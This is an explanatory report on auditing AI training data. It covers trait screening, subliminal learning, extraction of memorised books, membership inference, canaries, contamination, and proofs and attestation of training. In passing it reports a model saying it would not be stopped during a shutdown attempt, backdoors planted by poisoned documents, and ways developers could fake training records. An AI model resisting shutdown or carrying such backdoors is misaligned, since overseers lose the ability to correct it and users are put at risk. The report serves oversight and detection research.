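Attribution starts from something a trained model has done. A developer would rather know before training whether a dataset will push the model towards, say, deceiving its users. One approach uses the model's activations. Researchers have found directions in them, sometimes called persona vectors, that correspond to traits of character. Betley and colleagues report that adding or subtracting such a vector changes the amount of emergent misalignment. To screen a dataset, a developer could compare each answer in the data with the answer the model would have given by itself:

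score(z) = v · [ h(answer in the data) − h(model's own answer) ]

where h is the model's average activation on an answer and v is the direction for the trait. A high score means that training on z would probably strengthen the trait, even if the text looks harmless.

Blank and colleagues provide some evidence that internal directions can help detect traits in data that readers miss. When they pushed a model's activations along a trait's direction, the model became better at predicting text from a teacher with that trait, even filtered lists of numbers, when teacher and scorer were the same model. They could also predict which preferences would pass to a student, since across 16 animals the preferences that transferred were mostly those that the direction could produce by itself (a correlation of 0.75 in one model). Internal directions may also improve attribution. Sindlinger and colleagues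 cite work in which ordinary influence scores returned examples that shared only generic features with the query, while scores based on an internal concept found the relevant examples more directly.

In the same experiments, however, directions from one model did not reliably identify text from an unrelated one, and for one pair of models they made the numbers harder to predict. The prediction results are averages over sets of text, so they don't show that a developer could pick out individual bad examples. The developer must also choose which traits to screen for beforehand, and a screen for dishonesty, for example, would not detect a preference for owls.

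Such screens are more practical for fine-tuning data than for pre-training data. Running a model over a text takes about a third of the computation needed to train on it, so scoring a whole pre-training corpus with the full model would add at least a third to the computation for the run. Scoring a few thousand fine-tuning examples takes very little computation, and emergent misalignment and subliminal learning have both mainly appeared in fine-tuning.

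### Reading the data after a test has found a fault

Someone who reads a dataset to approve it has to anticipate every way it could affect a model. Once a test has found a fault, the reader knows what to look for. If users report that a certain phrase makes the model produce gibberish, the developer can search its index for the phrase and may find the poisoned documents within minutes, provided the phrase is in the corpus. Until someone notices the problem, readers and testers will probably both miss the backdoor, so combining data review with testing gives little protection against it.

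*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution's distinctive benefit is explanation. Dagli and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model complete a sentence about what it would do when humans tried to shut it down, and it answered that it would not be silenced or stopped. Their attribution method traced this answer to legal advice for federal contractors on what to do during a government shutdown. No reviewer would have removed that document as a safety risk. Because attribution accuracy is so low, the explanation could be wrong. To check it, the developer would have to retrain the model without such documents and test it again.

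Another of their experiments separates an item's presence in the data from its effect. They fine-tuned small models on a corpus containing planted copies of test questions. A text-comparison tool found about 90% of the copies, but it did equally well whether or not the model had memorised them. Two methods that depend on the model together found 74%, against about 1% by chance. An overseer can use the text-comparison tool to check whether test questions leaked, but also needs evidence from the model to judge whether the leak inflated a score.

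A developer can sometimes repair a fault without finding its source. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which further training on a small number of harmless examples greatly reduced emergent misalignment, even when the examples came from a different subject. But the developer will probably reuse much of the same data for its next model, so an untraced fault can come back.

Rereading the text would not help with subliminal learning, but the provenance record might. If it lists the model that generated each dataset, a developer who later finds that the model is misaligned can identify which datasets to discard and which models to retest. Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and data came from, as well as how models behave.

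Most of this is possible only for someone who holds both the weights and the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted document store or a model update. The model's developer can test the first explanation directly. A regulator who sees only the assistant's outputs has to infer the cause from them, with much less confidence. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that uses the changes in a student model's weights to identify the traits it has acquired, without access to the training data. The method still requires the weights, which regulators seldom have.

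## Detecting from a finished model what it was trained on

An author who suspects that a developer trained on their novel can usually use the finished model but cannot inspect its weights or training data. That access is sometimes enough, because a model may reproduce a long passage word for word, or assign slightly higher probabilities to text from its training data than to similar text that was not in it. Outsiders can use such traces to check a developer's account of its data, one item at a time. Testers can use them to find out whether the questions in a test were in a model's training data.

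### Memorised text and what counts as a match

A model has memorised a passage if its weights store the passage closely enough to reproduce it. Extraction means getting the model to output that passage. The standard test takes 100 tokens from a known text, gives the model the first 50 as a prompt, and counts a success if the model continues with exactly the next 50. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the field's minimum for a match. Shorter matches may be ordinary phrases. A match of any length is not evidence of memorisation if the prompt supplied the words, since any good chatbot can repeat the first line of *Harry Potter* when the prompt contains it.

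An examiner who can see the model's token probabilities does not have to wait for the passage to appear. The probability of a given continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Such products are usually tiny. Even if the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, p is only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%. They ran this test on 14 models with public weights, going through the full length of 200 books ten characters at a time.

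Most of the models had memorised little of most books, but there were exceptions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. Yet it had memorised almost all of *1984*, and when given just the opening words of the first *Harry Potter* book, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. Books3 also contains *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books. The study extracted no more than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim* from any model. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to how much of a particular book a model has memorised, and a failed extraction is not evidence that the developer left the book out of the training data.

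The researchers also tested text that the models could not have memorised. In a novel published after Llama's training, only the copyright notice and popular quotations came close to the threshold. Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, reproduced a few passages from a book in Books3. These were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible, which the model had probably learned from other sources. Extraction can thus show that a text was in the training data, but not which copy the developer used.

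Commercial products have safeguards against reciting books, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from one of the four products they tested and large parts of it from two others (*Extracting books from production language models*). Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less of the text.

### Comparing with text the model has not seen

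Some extraction methods succeed whether or not the model was trained on the text. One method searches for a prompt that makes the model output a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found that this worked on Llama 2 both for a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and for a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model was trained. The method therefore can't show that the model memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

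To correct for this, they run the same procedure on matched text from outside the training data. They tested OLMo 2, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cut-off and 5,000 from after it. When a match required only 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the earlier passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which is the false-positive rate. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore just predictable text. When a match required 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single later passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

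The comparison also separates what a model has memorised from what a user could extract from it. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the researchers used a later book by the same author to find the highest probability that unseen text reached. In Llama 3.1 70B, passages covering 68.5% of the novel exceeded that level, but only 12.3% of the novel could be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some passages were so improbable that a user would need more than 10^21 attempts to see them. They are still evidence about training, but only for an examiner who can read the token probabilities, which a chat window doesn't show.

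Disputes over what counts as a match now matter in lawsuits. Cooper wrote the note on misconceptions to challenge *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which reports that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. Prospective plaintiffs had been asking Cooper about citing it. The paper counts any run of five words that also appears in the book, pools matches from 100 attempts per excerpt, and uses prompts that contain detailed summaries of the passages sought. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which are hundreds of words long, are real extraction.

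Cooper helped develop the competing methods and so is not a neutral critic, but the objection seems right. In 24 of the paper's 243 results, the measure gives coverage of 20–51% even though no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words. Running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training would settle the matter, but the paper does not include this control.

### Membership inference

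Models do not memorise most of their training text well enough for anyone to extract it. Membership inference relies on a weaker signal, the model's loss on a text. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so predictable text has a low loss, and training lowers it further on the text the model sees. But a low loss alone is weak evidence that a text was in the training data, because a model predicts a standard legal notice well whether or not it trained on that particular copy. The examiner also needs to know what the loss would have been if the model had not trained on the text.

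One of the strongest methods, LiRA, estimates this by training many "reference" models on different samples of data, some with the item and some without it. It then compares how well each group explains the loss observed in the model under examination:

ratio = P(observed loss | item in the data) / P(observed loss | item not in the data)

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the item was in the training data. Nobody can afford to train reference models for a leading commercial model, since each would cost about as much as the original.

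Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, measured how well the membership inference test LiRA works at a smaller scale by training more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters. Under typical training conditions, AUROC stayed below 0.7 (random guessing scores 0.5), and for the largest model it was 0.553. The test does better when a model is trained on the same data repeatedly. For one small model, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised AUROC from 0.620 to 0.744. The less compute-intensive tests available to outsiders should do worse.

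Later results are much the same. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) covers every stage of training and matches the unseen texts to the seen ones much more carefully than earlier benchmarks. The best test scored 0.68. Curated mathematical data were much easier to detect than anything else.

Membership inference and extraction also detect different things. Of the training items that LiRA identified correctly, even the easiest to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts, so a successful membership test doesn't mean the model will ever output the text.

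### How many accusations would be false

The results from Hayes and colleagues can be used to work out how often such a test would accuse a developer wrongly. Of the 1,000 items that LiRA flagged most strongly, 713 had been in the training data and 287 had not. Half of all the items tested were members, so at this threshold the test flagged members about 2.5 times as often as non-members (713/287). If π is the share of members among the items an examiner tests, the share of flags that are correct is

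P(member | flagged) = 2.5π / (2.5π + 1 − π)

With π = 0.5 this gives 71%, as in the experiment. Suppose instead that a newspaper tests its whole archive against a model whose developer used one article in 100. With π = 0.01 the formula gives about 2.5%, so the developer would not have used 39 of every 40 flagged articles. Both figures are for the strongest flags from a method that no newspaper could afford to run. The newspaper also doesn't know π, which is roughly what it wants to find out.

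Pooling weak evidence from thousands of articles would reduce the noise. But the newspaper would need a comparison set that closely matches its archive, because with so many articles, even a slight difference in style could look like proof that the model was trained on them. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that even within a single author's blog, the posts used to fine-tune a model differed measurably from others held out at random. The paper proposes generating artificial posts for the comparison, but acknowledges that these may also differ from natural ones.

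Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that the difficulty is one of principle, because outsiders can't measure the test's false-positive rate. This rate is the chance that the test would flag the item if the developer had trained the same model without it, and measuring it would require retraining the model on data that outsiders don't have. Using newer articles as the comparison doesn't solve the problem, because they mention newer events and may be harder for the model to predict for that reason alone. Hayes and colleagues note that earlier studies reporting an AUROC of about 0.8 had relied on this kind of comparison.

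Comparing a published book with its unpublished drafts can falsely suggest that a model was trained on the book, because the model may have learned about the published version elsewhere. Suppose that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could have published "Leo Osborne" instead of "Harry Potter". A model trained only on Wikipedia would still assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found a related fault in older tests, which often flagged items the model had never seen because they resembled a training item. A developer could demonstrate this in court to discredit an auditor, they noted.

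The objection is strong against claims about one ordinary document, but it does not rule out every comparison. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues prove that their method keeps the false-positive rate below a chosen level if the unseen texts come from the same distribution as the suspected ones. They acknowledge that in practice researchers can only try to match the two as closely as possible. A rough match is usually good enough for long extracted passages, because the probabilities of memorised and unseen text can differ by many orders of magnitude, but it is usually not good enough for membership inference, which relies on small differences in loss.

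### Markers planted before training

A publisher can avoid the problem by planting a marker, known as a canary, before any developer collects the text. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article. Once a model is released, the examiner computes the model's loss on all billion possible numbers, or on a large sample, and ranks the true number among the alternatives.

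If the model never saw the marker, the true number has no special status. Out of a set X of possible markers, at most k can be among the top k, and the publisher was equally likely to draw any of them. Therefore

P(marker ranks in the top k | model never saw it) ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of possible markers. If the true number comes in the top 1,000 of a billion, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million. The examiner needs to know nothing about the model's other data or how the developer trained it, because the only randomness in the calculation is the publisher's own draw.

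Researchers often report the result as exposure, a measure that *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced:

exposure = log₂ |X| − log₂ (rank)

A marker that ranks 1,000th out of a billion has an exposure of about 20, and the maximum is about 30. Jagielski (2023) explains in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* that if the model has memorised nothing, the marker falls near the middle on average, which gives an exposure of about 1. The bound above also means that the probability of an exposure of e or more arising by chance is at most 2^(−e). Exposure does not measure the probability that a user will see the marker. A model can rank the true code first and still not produce it, so *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) measures recovery separately.

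The bound holds only if the publisher draws the marker truly at random and the draw does not affect the rest of the training data. A string hidden in a page's code is suitable because web crawlers will read it but hardly any people will, while a memorable phrase might spread to other sites. The publisher also has to be able to prove which marker it drew and when, which is one reason some policy proposals would have an official body register markers.

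Markers can't help with text that developers have already collected. A developer may also remove them when cleaning the data, deliberately or not, and a model may fail to memorise a marker that appeared only once in its training data. Failing to detect a marker therefore doesn't show that the developer didn't use the text. Publishers of machine-generated text can also watermark it by slightly biasing its choice of words in a secret pattern. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected such a watermark in a model when only 5% of its training text carried it.

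### Test questions in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, can make a test score meaningless. Suppose that a model can solve a share a of the questions by itself, and has memorised the answers to a share c of them, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. Then

score = a + c × (1 − a)

A model will score 72% if it can solve 60% of the questions and has memorised 30% of the answers, if it can solve 44% and has memorised half, or if it can solve 72% and has memorised none. An overseer who sees only the score can't tell these models apart. To do that, the overseer needs to know what was in the training data or have another way to detect leaked answers.

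Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is when the test measures an ability such as solving mathematics problems. It could be more dangerous in a safety test, because a model that has learned the expected answers to a published set of harmful requests may refuse all of them and still comply with unpublished ones.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) describes a way to detect leaks without the training data. Most test files list their questions in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file should have no preference for that order, but a model trained on it tends to memorise the sequence as well as the questions. The examiner measures the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, shuffles the questions m times, and measures it again for each shuffle. The p-value is

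(1 + number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order) / (m + 1)

If the model assigns none of 999 shuffled versions of the test set as high a probability as the published order, the p-value is 0.001. The reasoning is the same as for a canary, with the published order as the marker. The method worked on test sets of only 1,000 questions that appeared just a few times in the training data.

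The method's developers audited four popular models and found little evidence of widespread contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the method to tests in many languages, with a p-value threshold of 0.001, and flagged every model it examined except the base version of Google's Gemma. The two results are compatible because they concern different tests, and they show that a model can be clean on one test and contaminated on another. All of these models are now several generations old.

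The method can give a false positive if the file runs from easy questions to hard ones, because a model might assign a higher probability to the published order without having seen it. A developer that shuffles the questions before training, or trains on paraphrases of them, leaves no order to detect. The examiner also needs the model's probabilities for long stretches of text. A positive result shows that the file was in the training data but not how much it raised the score.

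Testers can measure that by writing new questions of the same difficulty and seeing how far the score falls. Researchers can also contaminate a model on purpose, so that they know the right answer when they evaluate a detection method. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) does this by fine-tuning models on math competition problems.

Test sets therefore need data governance of their own. The people who maintain them should record when they wrote each question, who has seen it and which models they have tested with it, and should replace questions that leak. They can also add a canary to the file, so that careful developers can filter the file out and examiners can look for the canary in the models of developers who didn't. Keeping the questions private helps, but a tester who runs them on a developer's servers gives the developer a copy, so the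 two sides need to agree on what the developer may store. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test for wrong answers or badly chosen questions.

The comparison texts for membership tests need the same care. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* points out that once someone discloses held-out text to prove a case, developers may train on it, so it can no longer serve as unseen text for later models.

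### A regulator's test for anonymity

European data protection law covers information about identifiable people. If a model trained on personal data is anonymous, the law does not apply to running it, even if the developer collected the data unlawfully. Developers therefore have a strong motive to claim anonymity. In December 2024, after a request from the Irish data protection authority, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, set out how to judge such claims.

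The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model can qualify as anonymous only if the likelihood is "insignificant" that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The data protection authority must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that anyone can download may therefore need tougher testing than one that only employees can access.

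Under the opinion, authorities should examine both documents and tests. The documents should show how the developer chose its sources, filtered out personal data and limited memorisation during training. The tests should cover known attacks, including membership inference and attempts to make the model reproduce its training data. The opinion states that passing these tests is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer's measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

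This seems the right way to combine the two, because a single successful extraction can refute a claim of anonymity but no number of failures can prove it. The developer therefore also has to explain why the model should contain nothing to extract. The standard is also demanding because it applies to every person in the data. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* despite its average rate of 0.6%, and a low average could equally hide the fact that a model had memorised one person's address because it appears on hundreds of web pages.

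### Song lyrics in a Munich court

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple queries. On 11 November 2025 the court largely ruled in GEMA's favour.

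The outputs served as evidence of what the models contained. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that the GPT-4 and GPT-4o versions of ChatGPT held the lyrics in reproducible form, and it treated this memorisation as a reproduction under copyright law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court held that the German copyright exception for text and data mining does not cover memorisation. By contrast, Ahmed and colleagues note that in the first two American judgments on training language models, the courts found no compelling evidence that the models could output the plaintiffs' works.

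The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in the model and in its outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. According to the legal database IRIS Merlin, OpenAI must also disclose how far it has reproduced the lyrics and how much revenue it made from doing so. Evidence that GEMA could gather by querying a chatbot led to an order for records that only OpenAI holds.

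Compliance is harder for the model than for its outputs, because a developer can filter the lyrics out of a chat but cannot easily remove them from the weights. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court recognised this difficulty but still made the developer responsible for preventing further infringement. A post on the legal blog TechnoLlama describes parts of the reasoning as helpful and others as unconvincing.

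According to MME (2026), OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, so the ruling is not yet final. The first court chose not to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, but it mentioned a pending Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the Court of Justice is expected to clarify some of the same questions.

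## Proving that the declared data produced the model

A regulator that has a developer's training dataset and finished model can use traces in the model to confirm that it trained on particular items. The regulator also needs to establish that the model was trained on exactly this dataset, with nothing added or left out, and that the model testers examine is the one customers use.

Undeclared additions to the training data are the hardest thing to rule out. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, gives the example of a developer that trains a model first on a private collection of scraped text and then on the trust's data. Tests might confirm that the model had trained on the trust's documents, but the model would still contain whatever it had learned from the private collection.

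Hashes solve a small part of the problem. A developer that publishes the hash of its dataset, which cryptographers call a commitment, cannot later substitute another dataset without detection, because the hashes would differ. But a developer can publish the hash of a dataset it never used, so the overseer also needs evidence that the developer trained the model on the committed data.

### Rerunning parts of the training

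*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls any method that supplies this evidence a "proof-of-training-data". In the paper's own version, the developer saves checkpoints throughout training and gives the verifier a transcript of the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The verifier picks a segment of the run, loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Rerunning everything would be impractical, because a government that did so would need as much computing power as all the developers it audited used for training.

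If 1% of the segments are false, the chance that n random checks include at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^n

which reaches 95% at about 300 checks. For a run with 10,000 segments, 300 checks would cost about 3% of the original computation. The weakness is the same as in sampling documents. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, the same 300 checks will find it 3% of the time. Using many short segments also means keeping many checkpoints. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, 10,000 copies would take up two million gigabytes.

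An honest rerun never gives exactly the same weights. Chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and the small differences build up. The verifier therefore measures

error = (distance between the rerun's weights and the reported ones) / (average distance the two moved during the segment)

and accepts the segment if the error is below a tolerance. A tolerance that is too tight leads to false accusations, and a loose one leaves room to cheat.

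Choi and colleagues also found a cheaper test to decide which segments to rerun. Just after a model trains on a document, it predicts that document unusually well, and the advantage then fades. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they compute

memorisation = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on d)

In a true transcript, this value jumps for a segment's documents at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. The verifier can check 1% of the documents in every segment without any retraining, using 1.3% as much compute as the training run. The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. The test detected fake checkpoints that the researchers had made by averaging real ones, as well as segments where they had skipped some of the declared data.

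A developer might instead construct a false history that passes every rerun. It could start from weights already close to the finished model, or arrange harmless documents in an order that pushes the weights towards that model. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive both the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single character in one document would then produce a completely different order, which would not fit the pattern of memorisation in the checkpoints. They argue, without a formal proof, that finding a second dataset to fit the same model would be infeasible.

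The memorisation test cannot detect undeclared documents, because the verifier doesn't have them to test, but rerunning segments of the training can reveal a large enough addition. When the researchers added computer code amounting to 5% of the data in one of the 18 segments, the weights moved noticeably further than in neighbouring segments, and retraining that segment confirmed the discrepancy. But that addition was about 0.3% of the data for the whole run, a far larger share than the 250 poisoned documents that can plant a backdoor. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest addition confined to a few segments, and that it cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. It is better suited to checking broad claims about how much data the developer used and whether a large part of it was of an undeclared kind.

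The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces data during the run, so nobody can fix the data's order in advance. This is a serious gap, since developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce segments of the run, and it sees the data, the weights and the code. Other researchers have worked on making reruns match more exactly, which would let the verifier tighten the tolerance and notice smaller additions in the segments it checks, but it would still have to check as many segments.

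### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For training, the statement is that running a declared program on the dataset with a given hash produced the weights with a given hash.

Checking a proof can take much less work than repeating the calculation. Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. If a developer claims that A × B = C, the verifier can choose a random column of numbers r and check whether

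A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes far fewer operations than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, as long as the verifier chooses r after the developer has committed to all three matrices. Practical systems use more elaborate checks of this kind, which also keep the matrices hidden.

With a cryptographic proof, the verifier has to trust only the cryptography and the software that implements it, not the developer or a chip maker. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs still reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

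The main obstacle is the computing time needed to produce the proof, which has to cover every step of training. According to figures compiled in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system called Kaizen needed 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image network with 10.1 million parameters. The GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues used had 18,000 steps. At Kaizen's rate, proving that many steps would take about six months, even for a network a twelfth of GPT-2's size.

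If such proofs became efficient enough, they could also improve data audits. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a two-stage system. The developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request the result of a calculation on the hidden data, with a proof that the developer computed it correctly. For example, an auditor could learn how many documents match a list of pirated books without seeing the corpus or taking the developer's word for the count.

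Fine-tuning is much easier to prove than pre-training. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves each step of low-rank fine-tuning for models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for a similar method, so proving a run of 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours. Both methods take the original model as given. They can show, for example, that a developer fine-tuned a model on the declared medical records, but they provide no evidence about the data used to train the original model.

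Despite its name, the system that Liang and colleagues propose proves a model's test score, not how the model was trained. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the committed model's score on them. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer can't adjust the model to suit the questions. Liang and colleagues estimate, from measurements of separate operations, that proving takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens of text. The developer sees the questions, so the auditor would need new ones for the next model.

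### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor can also use a key built into its hardware to sign an attestation, a statement of which program ran on which data.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies this to large models. The processor first hashes the program as it loads. The program then hashes the dataset, the settings and the other inputs, trains the model, and hashes the resulting weights. The processor signs these hashes, together with a report from the graphics chip that did most of the computing. A verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones, without seeing the data or the weights.

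Training datasets are usually too large for protected memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk, where the developer could alter a file between the check and its use. The program therefore hashes each record as it reads it. Training software reads records in random order, so Chantasantitam and colleagues combine the hashes by multiplication:

combined hash = h(record 1) × h(record 2) × … × h(record n)

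The product is the same in any order. The calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the product to a fixed length. Each record's hash also includes its position in the dataset, so nobody can swap one record for another unnoticed.

This method detects small additions that reruns miss, because even one extra document would change the combined hash. If an examiner has inspected a dataset in a secure room and recorded its hash, an attestation with the same hash shows that the developer trained on those files and not on a doctored copy.

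Hashing the data as the program read them added little time. Training GPT-2 took 5.6% longer, and fine-tuning models with up to 8 billion parameters took at most 2.3% longer. These figures exclude the overhead of the protected mode itself, which Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, put at about 10–13% for training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters on eight chips. With a faster, less precise number format, the larger of the two overheads they report was 24%. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and did not test whether the protection is secure.

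None of these studies attested a training run on the scale of a leading model. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the links between the NVIDIA H100 chips used in the study are unprotected, although the next generation encrypts them. Asad and Grunseid used the newer chips, but on only one machine, and they explain that the protected mode blocks the fastest way to send data between machines.

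The verifier also has to trust the chip makers and anyone with physical access to the machines. In 2025 researchers showed that a device inserted between a server's memory and its circuit board can be used to extract secrets from the protected area. An attacker who obtained the signing key could forge attestations. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix because the company did not design its protection to withstand physical attacks, and Intel (2025) also treats them as out of scope. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls waiting for new hardware unrealistic and proposes that organisations vouch for particular machines instead.

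This objection is more serious for AI oversight than for ordinary cloud computing. A hospital that rents a server mainly worries about outsiders and dishonest staff at the cloud company, whereas a developer with its own data centre controls the machines that would produce evidence against it. Attestation would be more convincing if someone else ran the data centre, or if inspectors could seal the machines and visit them.

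### Linking the tested model to the deployed one

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted hardware to link a test result to the model the public uses. The auditor loads encrypted test questions into a protected area of the hardware and the developer loads the encrypted model, so neither sees the other's material. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model and the test. This statement goes into a public log. When a customer uses the model, the protected program checks that the model's hash matches the log and attaches an attestation to each answer.

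The prototype ran on ordinary processors. It produced fewer than two tokens per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the same model on a graphics chip. More recent hardware has removed much of that overhead. Chantasantitam and colleagues ran a general-knowledge test on a protected graphics chip, and it took 1–11% longer with attestation than without.

Because of memory limits, Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of an 8-billion-parameter model. It answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. Their scheme can attest that the tested model is a compressed copy of the full one, and they would let a developer deploy the full model based on the copy's results. That seems too lenient for a safety test, because the full model may be able to do something dangerous that the copy cannot. An attested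 score also doesn't show that the testers brought out the model's full ability, or that the developer deployed it with the same system prompt and filters.

The table sets out what an overseer would rely on with each method and how far researchers have taken it.

| Method | What the overseer must trust | What the overseer sees | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning segments | Its own computers | Data, weights and code | 124 million parameters; 1 billion for the memorisation pattern |
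| Zero-knowledge proof of full training | Cryptography | The training procedure | 10.1 million |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | Cryptography, and the developer's account of the original model | The fine-tuning procedure | 13 billion |
| Attested training | Chip makers, and whoever controls the machines | Hashes and the training program | 124 million; 8 billion for fine-tuning |
| Attested test | The same | Hashes and scores | 8 billion |

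Attestation looks like the most practical of these methods for large models, because its overhead is already tolerable and the remaining work is largely engineering. It is also the only one that a developer might defeat by attaching a device to its own server.

### Records of computing use

All these methods cover only the training runs that a developer chooses to submit, so a developer could provide valid proofs for one model and train another in secret. Records of computing use can help reveal secret training, because large-scale training needs many chips. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal that cloud companies keep such records and help verify them, which would give overseers a source other than the developer. Overseers would not have this source for a developer that trains on its own chips.

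The records can also be checked against the declared data. By a common rule of thumb,

training operations ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens)

A developer that declares 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens should have used about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. If the records show 9 × 10^24, the overseer can ask what the rest were for. The explanation may be innocent, such as failed runs or experiments, but the developer may also have trained the model further on data it didn't declare.

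Computing records show that training took place and roughly how much, but not what the data contained. Training on pirated novels takes as many operations as training on the same number of licensed tokens, and a few hundred poisoned documents would change the total too little to notice. The total is also an unreliable guide to what a model can do. Ansari lists ways to build a capable model with relatively little recorded training, such as fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of one, or letting the finished model compute for longer on each question.

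### Claims that remain out of reach

No proof about training can establish that the developer obtained a file lawfully. A bought e-book and a pirated copy can be identical files with the same hash. Akgül and colleagues include licence records in the developer's commitment, but their proof would still be valid if the developer entered a false licence. The commitment does at least hold the developer to its statement, so a publisher with no record of the contract can dispute it later.

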